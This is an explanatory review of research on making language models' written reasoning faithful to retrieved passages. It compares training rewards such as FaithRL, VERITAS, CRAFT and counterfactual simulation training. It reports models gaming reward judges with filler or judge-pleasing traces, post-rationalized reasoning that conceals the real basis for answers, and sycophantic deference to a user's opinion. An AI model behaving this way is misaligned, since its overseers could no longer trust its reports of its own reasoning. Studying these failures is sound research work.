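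The same paper cites a study in which a model kept relying on its earlier reasoning after researchers swapped its input image. A new message from the user could make the model use the changed image. A similar problem could arise in RAG if a company assistant's source document changed during a conversation. Asking the question again might then be safer than letting the assistant continue from its earlier reasoning, though nobody seems to have tested this with text.

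If the argument from necessity carries over, traces should be most informative for questions that combine several unfamiliar documents, because the model has neither the answer nor a shortcut to it in memory. They should be least informative for a single well-known fact, where the model can settle on an answer such as "Berlin" at once and then write about whichever passage agrees. Even when the question combines unfamiliar documents, the trace would mainly record the facts the model combined. It might not reveal that the model chose one passage over another because it came first, and passage order did influence the models tested on contradictory passages.

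A system can also act on what a trace leaves out. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) describes a wrapper that checks whether the explanation credits a hint and, if it doesn't, removes the hint and has the model answer again. If the model is deterministic and the checker makes no mistakes, this guarantees a perfect score on the hint test, because an uncredited hint can no longer affect the final answer. A RAG system could do the same with passages that the trace doesn't credit. The extra run would take time, and the method wouldn't catch passages that the trace credits but the model never used.

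## Can training make reasoning follow the evidence, and at what cost in accuracy?

Training can make a model's written reasoning agree more closely with its passages, and in most experiments it has also made the answers more accurate. One method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on hard multi-hop questions from 35.8% to 53.1%, and the share of its reasoning traces that a judge accepted from 58.5% to 83.9%. The same method made a much smaller model's answers much worse. Most of these methods reward agreement between pieces of text, and a model can produce that agreement with a trace that had no effect on its answer.

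### Good answers from ungrounded traces

Outcome rewards ignore the reasoning trace, so Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, measured how often small reasoning models reach good answers through bad traces. They asked the models questions about news articles from the NewsQA dataset, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checked every answer and every sentence of each trace against the article. Phrases that state no facts, such as "Wait, I need to think", did not count as errors. The table gives percentages.

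| Model | Grounded answers | Traces with no ungrounded sentence | Traces with no ungrounded key step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 67.4 | 6.0 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 92.0 | 28.4 | 52.9 |

A single ungrounded sentence fails the whole trace, so the 6% is less alarming than it looks. When the 1.5B model answered correctly, 21% of the sentences in its traces were ungrounded. If errors fell at random at that rate, only about 6% of twelve-sentence traces would have none.

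Many of those sentences may also have had no effect on the answer. Nie and colleagues therefore looked for the key steps by hiding one sentence at a time and measuring how much less likely the answer became. They started with the sentence that affected the answer most, found the earlier sentence that most affected that one, and repeated this until they reached the article. Even when only these key steps are counted, 61% of the 1.5B model's traces contained an ungrounded one.

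To test whether the false steps do harm, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 traces that contained a false step but ended in a correct answer. For each trace, GPT-5.2 wrote five new questions that a model with the same misunderstanding would probably get wrong. The 1.5B model gave ungrounded answers to 59.5% of the final set of questions, and Qwen3-1.7B to 48.8%.

These rates are hard to interpret. The researchers asked each question five times and kept only the question, out of five, that the model got wrong most often. They had also told GPT-5.2 to add distractors and make the wrong answer look obvious. Without a comparison set of equally tricky questions on other points, one can't tell how many errors came from the original misunderstanding.

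Nie and colleagues also trained the 1.5B model with an outcome reward alone. As training went on, its answers became better grounded, but more of its traces contained ungrounded sentences. Longer traces could explain part of that increase. The result fits the concern about outcome rewards, as does the earlier finding that they left search agents' citations no more faithful.

### How group-relative policy optimisation works

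DeepSeek trained R1 with a form of reinforcement learning called group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), and many later methods build on it. The model makes several attempts at the same question, and each attempt i gets a reward rᵢ. The algorithm then calculates how much better or worse the attempt did than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. If this value, called the advantage, is positive, training makes the tokens of that attempt more likely. If it is negative, training makes them less likely. Other terms keep each update small.

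Suppose a model tries four times to answer where the director of *Inception* was born. The table compares an outcome reward with a reward that adds one point for a grounded trace.

| Trace | Answer | Outcome reward | Advantage | Reward with trace point | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds Nolan in passage 1 and his birthplace in passage 2 | London | 1 | +1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| Names Spielberg as the director | London | 1 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
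| Gives Spielberg's birthplace correctly but never identifies the director | Cincinnati | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Names Spielberg as the director | Cincinnati | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |

The outcome rewards average 0.5 and each differs from it by 0.5, so σ is 0.5 and every advantage is +1 or −1. Training then reinforces the false statement in the second trace as strongly as the sound reasoning in the first. With the extra point, the average is 1 and σ is about 0.71. Training no longer reinforces the second trace, but it also stops discouraging the third, which ends in a wrong answer.

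A smaller bonus avoids that problem but has less effect. If a grounded trace earns 0.05 points instead of 1, the advantages are +1.05, +0.95, −0.95 and −1.05, so training reinforces the two correct answers almost equally.

As a side effect, dividing by σ can give a group of good attempts the same advantages as a group of bad ones. *From Sufficiency to Reflection* (He, Gutiérrez Basulto and Pan, 2025) illustrates this with two groups of five attempts, whose rewards rise in equal steps from 0.8 to 1.0 in one group and from 0 to 0.2 in the other.

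So a tiny bonus can have a large effect when all the answers are right. If all four attempts answer "London" and only one earns the 0.05 bonus, that attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58. Training then makes three correct attempts less likely because of a difference in their traces.

### Scoring each sentence of the trace

Nie and colleagues' own method, FaithRL, rewards each sentence of the trace separately when the final answer is correct. A sentence gets +1 if Vectara's classifier HHEM finds it grounded in the passages and −1 if not. If the answer is wrong, every token gets −1, so the third attempt in the table above would earn nothing for its grounded trace.

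FaithRL also changes how the model produces its attempts, by cutting the trace just before a sentence that HHEM flags and having the model continue from there. The old and new versions share the same beginning, so any difference in their rewards must come from what follows. For the 1.5B model, the new version earned a higher reward 83% of the time, but 61% of the new versions still contained ungrounded material, compared with 88% of the originals.

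The researchers trained three small models on 8,000 multi-hop questions and tested them on five question sets. The table shows, in per cent, the average groundedness of the answers and their accuracy, measured by word overlap with the correct answer.

| Model | Before training | After outcome reward | After FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B distilled from R1 | 66.2 / 44.9 | 77.3 / 38.7 | 79.8 / 62.3 |
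| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3 / 60.2 | 80.0 / 63.7 | 83.5 / 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 / 69.3 | 81.8 / 69.9 | 91.5 / 73.7 |

FaithRL improved both measures for all three models, so it did not reduce accuracy here. The comparison with the outcome reward is less convincing for the 1.5B model, because that reward lowered the model's accuracy by six points even though it is given for correct answers. Either the training went badly or the answers became wordier, which lowers a word-overlap score. The Qwen models, where FaithRL's accuracy was one to four points higher than the outcome reward's, probably give a better idea of its advantage.

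The traces also became better grounded. Among those that led to correct answers, the share of ungrounded sentences fell from 21.0% to 7.5% for the 1.5B model and from 8.3% to 5.4% for Qwen3-1.7B. Shorter traces alone would not produce these drops, because the figures are shares of sentences.

Most of the gain in answer groundedness depended on the repeated attempts. When Nie and colleagues removed them but kept the sentence scores, the 1.5B model's answers were grounded 67.2% of the time, hardly more than before training, though its accuracy still rose to 54.3%.

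FaithRL also did best on the tricky questions that GPT-5.2 had written. The 1.5B model's answers were grounded 65.5% of the time after FaithRL, 52.9% after the outcome reward and 40.5% before training. The model trained with the outcome reward did better than the untrained one, although Nie and colleagues take these results as evidence that outcome rewards lead to more severe errors. Both trained versions had an advantage, because the researchers had chosen questions that were hard for the untrained model.

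### Rewarding the use of search results

VERITAS, the training method from *Beyond Correctness*, rewards an agent for correct answers and for consistency between the retrieved text, its thoughts and its answer. Zhou and colleagues added it to Search-R1, whose thoughts often did not reflect the text it had just retrieved. A correct answer earns 1 point, a thought that reflects the retrieved text earns up to 0.05, and an answer that appears in the last thought earns up to 0.02. Larger bonuses lowered accuracy. They did not reward queries for following from the preceding thought, since most already did.

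VERITAS uses an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, which estimates the expected reward with a second model instead of a group average.

The best version rewarded only correct answers and the use of retrieved text. Across seven question sets, the average share of thoughts that used the retrieved text rose from 60.8% to 69.7%, and accuracy rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. The share rose much more on Natural Questions (from 76.2% to 93.3%) than on 2Wiki's multi-hop questions (from 34.9% to 35.4%).

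The timing of the bonus also mattered. In the best version, the model trained on correct answers alone for one pass through the data, and the bonus then grew gradually. When Zhou and colleagues applied the bonus from the start, 76.6% of thoughts used the retrieved text, but accuracy was 43.3%. They argue that an early bonus limits exploration because the model settles on a way of writing that earns the bonus before trying enough ways to search and reason.

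The evidence that the early bonus hurts accuracy is fairly thin. Its accuracy of 43.3% is no worse than Search-R1's, so the bonus prevented a gain rather than causing a loss. More than half of the 1.4-point difference comes from Bamboogle, where the gap is seven questions. On 2Wiki, the early bonus gave slightly higher accuracy and raised the use of retrieved text to 59.5%.

### Checking the plan, documents, reasoning and answer

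Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, present CRAFT, a method that divides the model's output into four labelled parts: a plan of sub-questions, a list of the documents it will use, reasoning from those documents, and an answer. The retrieved documents are fixed, so the model does no searching.

An LLM judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, makes four checks:

- The reasoning follows the plan.
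- The reasoning cites only documents on the list.
- The cited documents support the reasoning.
- The answer follows from the reasoning.

The average of these checks is one of four equally weighted rewards. The others are for using the right format, listing the documents that the benchmark marks as evidence, and giving exactly the right answer.

One question required the model to find the creator of the television series *MacGruder and Loud*, the creator's nationality, and the average income in that country. Before training, the 7B model identified Aaron Spelling, then confused him with a singer in another document and concluded that he was English. It still gave the correct answer, the average income in the United States, but cited a document it had not listed. After training, it identified Spelling, recognized that he was American, gave the same figure, and passed all four checks.

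The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, followed by the percentage of traces that the judge accepted overall.

| Question set | Before training | CRAFT without the judge's reward | Full CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 35.8 / 58.5 | 51.5 / 82.0 | 53.1 / 83.9 |
| HotpotQA | 56.5 / 83.3 | 62.5 / 94.8 | 64.1 / 96.3 |
| 2Wiki | 57.9 / 76.9 | 76.5 / 94.7 | 78.2 / 96.8 |

At this size, CRAFT improved the reasoning traces without reducing accuracy. But the middle column shows that most of the improvement came without a reward for faithful reasoning. The judge's reward added less than two points on average to either measure and made training take 23% longer.

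One reason may be the reward for listing the right documents, which a benchmark can supply but a company's own questions usually can't. This reward wasn't essential, however. Liu and colleagues also trained a version that produced only reasoning and an answer, and rewarded only the format and the correct answer. On MuSiQue, the judge accepted 81.7% of its traces, up from 76.5% before training, and on 2Wiki it accepted 91.3%, up from 86.7%. On HotpotQA, it accepted slightly fewer than before.

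So an outcome reward does not always make traces worse, although it did for Nie and colleagues' 1.5B model. The model here is larger, and giving each trace one overall verdict is less strict than failing it for any ungrounded sentence.

One can test whether planning helps by comparing CRAFT with a version that leaves out the plan but keeps the document list, the reasoning and the answer.

| Question set | Untrained, with plan | Untrained, no plan | Trained, with plan | Trained, no plan |
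|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 35.8 / 58.5 | 34.2 / 66.2 | 53.1 / 83.9 | 51.3 / 82.5 |
| HotpotQA | 56.5 / 83.3 | 54.6 / 87.8 | 64.1 / 96.3 | 65.3 / 96.4 |
| 2Wiki | 57.9 / 76.9 | 55.6 / 77.4 | 78.2 / 96.8 | 75.3 / 94.4 |

Before training, including a plan raised answer accuracy by about two points but led the judge to accept fewer traces, partly because a trace with a plan has one more check to pass. After training, the plan helped on MuSiQue and 2Wiki but slightly lowered accuracy on HotpotQA. The benefit was modest, and outputs with a plan were over 60% longer.

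The trained 7B model was less reliable on unfamiliar material. On questions about news articles from a different benchmark, accuracy rose from 56.6% to 63.5% and the share of accepted traces rose from 19.0% to 48.7%, which means more than half still failed.

### Rewarding a search that finds enough

He et al. first examined the mistakes of a 3B search agent they had trained with an outcome reward. In 48% of its wrong answers on 2Wiki and 31% on MuSiQue, the retrieved text and reasoning contained enough information for the right answer. In one trace, the agent wrote that one film director was born in 1936 and another in 1923, then concluded that the director born in 1936 was older.

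The training method TIRESRAG-R1 adds three rewards to the one for a correct answer. An LLM judge gives the first if the reasoning trace and retrieved documents are sufficient to derive the correct answer, and the second for the quality of the reasoning. The model may also reconsider its answer and search again, and the third reward adds a point if it changes a wrong answer to a right one and subtracts a point for the reverse.

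To stop the model from pursuing these rewards at the expense of accuracy, He and colleagues multiply them by a weight that falls towards zero near the end of training:

aₜ = 1 / (1 + exp((t − 0.9T) / 10)),

where t is the current step and T the total number of steps. VERITAS has the opposite schedule, with the bonus arriving late and staying. Nobody has compared the two schedules on the same model, so it isn't clear which is better.

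TIRESRAG-R1 averaged 39.3% exact-match accuracy on four multi-hop datasets, compared with 33.8% for training with the outcome reward alone. It also searched slightly less and wrote shorter traces. But the gain depended on the whole combination, since accuracy fell below that of the outcome reward alone without the reward for sufficient information (31.4%) or the reward for revision (31.5%). When the researchers did not filter out questions that the model got right on every attempt or wrong on every attempt, training collapsed in its later stages and accuracy fell to 16.4%.

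These results show that rewarding intermediate steps can improve answers. They provide little evidence on whether the final model's traces are better grounded, because the main comparisons score only its answers.

### How models game these rewards

A model can be rewarded for faithful reasoning even when its reasoning isn't useful. CRAFT's smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, is the clearest case. With the full four-part output, it answered at most 1.4% of the questions correctly on any of the three sets. Without the plan, it got none exactly right, yet the judge accepted 84% to 91% of its reasoning traces.

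The way GRPO compares attempts probably explains this. If a model gets a question wrong every time, the answer reward is zero for the whole group and cannot favour one attempt over another. The advantages then depend only on format, citations and the judge's checks, so the model learns to satisfy those. The model's size alone was not the problem, because it answered 24% to 37% of the questions correctly after training to write only an answer.

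FaithRL's sentence scores encouraged a different trick, writing true sentences that added nothing. A model could, for example, earn a point each time it restated the same fact from a passage. Nie and colleagues therefore compare each sentence with the most similar earlier one, and deduct more each time the model repeats an idea. They also penalize repeated strings of words. Without this second penalty, the 1.5B model's accuracy fell from 62.3% to 54.7%.

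VERITAS could have a similar problem, since its judge may give a high score to a thought that merely mentions a passage. TIRESRAG-R1 applies a small penalty to attempts whose reasoning and answer scores conflict, but this can't help when the answer is right and the judge has scored the reasoning incorrectly.

### When the judge is wrong

A judge's errors matter more in training than in testing, because training gives the model many chances to find and repeat whatever the judge wrongly accepts. Measured against human labels for 200 of the 1.5B model's responses, HHEM had 83% recall and 86% precision. If these figures refer to ungrounded sentences, HHEM missed about one in six of them, and about one in seven of its flags was wrong.

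The choice of checker can determine whether training helps. Nie and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-8B instead of HHEM scoring the sentences. Groundedness fell from 90.1% before training to 83.4% after, and accuracy fell from 69.3% to 67.4%.

CRAFT uses the same judge for training and testing, which could inflate its scores. To check this, two people assessed 500 of the trained 7B model's traces on MuSiQue, and the judge agreed with them 93% of the time. The judge rated the reasoning as supported by the cited documents in 80.0% of the traces, compared with 78.4% for the people. This makes it less likely that inflated scores explain CRAFT's large overall gains. But the reward based on the judge added only about two points, and a difference that small could come from traces that suit this particular judge.

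VERITAS has a similar weakness. The model that gave the bonus during training also measured how often the finished agent used its passages. That model's judgments were checked against a person's on examples from Search-R1 before the new training, so the check can't show whether VERITAS had learned to exploit the model's mistakes.

### What these rewards improved

FaithRL compares the trace with the passages, VERITAS compares neighbouring pieces of a search run, and CRAFT does some of both. All three methods compare texts, so a model that chose its answer immediately could still receive every reward. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that CRAFT's faithfulness refers to the written trace, not the computation behind it.

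Better agreement is still useful because a reader who checks such a trace will find fewer false statements. But it could also make post-rationalization harder to detect, since training removes the contradictions that would otherwise reveal it.

Nie and colleagues' analysis of key steps comes closest to testing whether the reasoning causes the answer. They chose the steps that most affected the answer's probability. The share of these steps that were ungrounded fell from 19.3% to 5.0% when the 1.5B model answered correctly. But the procedure always finds a most influential sentence, even when no sentence has much influence. Running an alteration test before and after training would give stronger evidence that the answers had come to depend more on the traces.

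### Rewarding traces that predict behaviour

Another approach is to reward a trace for helping to predict how the model would answer if the question changed. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) start with a question that contains a hint, such as a user's opinion. A second model, the simulator, reads the question, the trace and the answer, and predicts what the first model would answer without the hint. If the prediction is right, the trace counts as faithful.

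When the simulator predicts incorrectly, the first model rewrites its own trace to state how the hint affected it, and it has up to ten attempts to get a correct prediction. Training then makes the helpful traces more likely and the misleading ones less likely. The model may still follow hints, because the method rewards only accurately reporting whether it did.

In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut and said they thought it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted this opinion but presented "no" as its own moral judgement. After training, it reasoned that the act was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no. The answer was as deferential as before, but a reader could now see why the model gave it.

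Hase and Potts measured success with

score = √(d × c),

where d is how often the simulator detects a hint's influence when there was some, and c is how often it correctly finds none. A model that always claimed to have followed the hint would therefore score zero. For gpt-oss-120b, training raised the score by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On one of them, a set of logical inference problems, detection rose from 12% to 87%, while false alarms stayed below 3%. Describing the test to a model in its prompt also helped, but much less than training did.

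These models, with up to 235 billion parameters, are far larger than those in the FaithRL and CRAFT experiments. The gains carried over to kinds of hint that were not in the training data. Accuracy usually fell by one or two points. Hase and Potts suspect that adding a reward for correct answers would prevent most of this drop, but they did not test it.

The method worked much less well outside this setting. In a separate experiment, an LLM wrote related questions, for instance by asking about a different substance or changing "most" to "least". Training improved the simulator's predictions by only about two points, and on two of the four question sets this gain came from the model's answers becoming more predictable, not from better traces. Learning to report hints did not help on these questions either.

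Hints against an answer were also difficult. Training raised Qwen3-235B's score from 34% to 72% for hints that favoured an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints that an answer was wrong.

Hase and Potts did not test retrieval, but their method would suit it. Suppose a lease gives a notice period of 60 days, and a researcher changes this to 45. If the trace presents the lease as the source of the answer, a simulator should predict that the model will now answer 45. If the model relies on memory and still answers 60, that prediction would be wrong, and the trace would lose the reward even though every sentence in it agreed with the original lease. The weak results for hints against an answer suggest that such training may work less well when a passage mainly rules an answer out.
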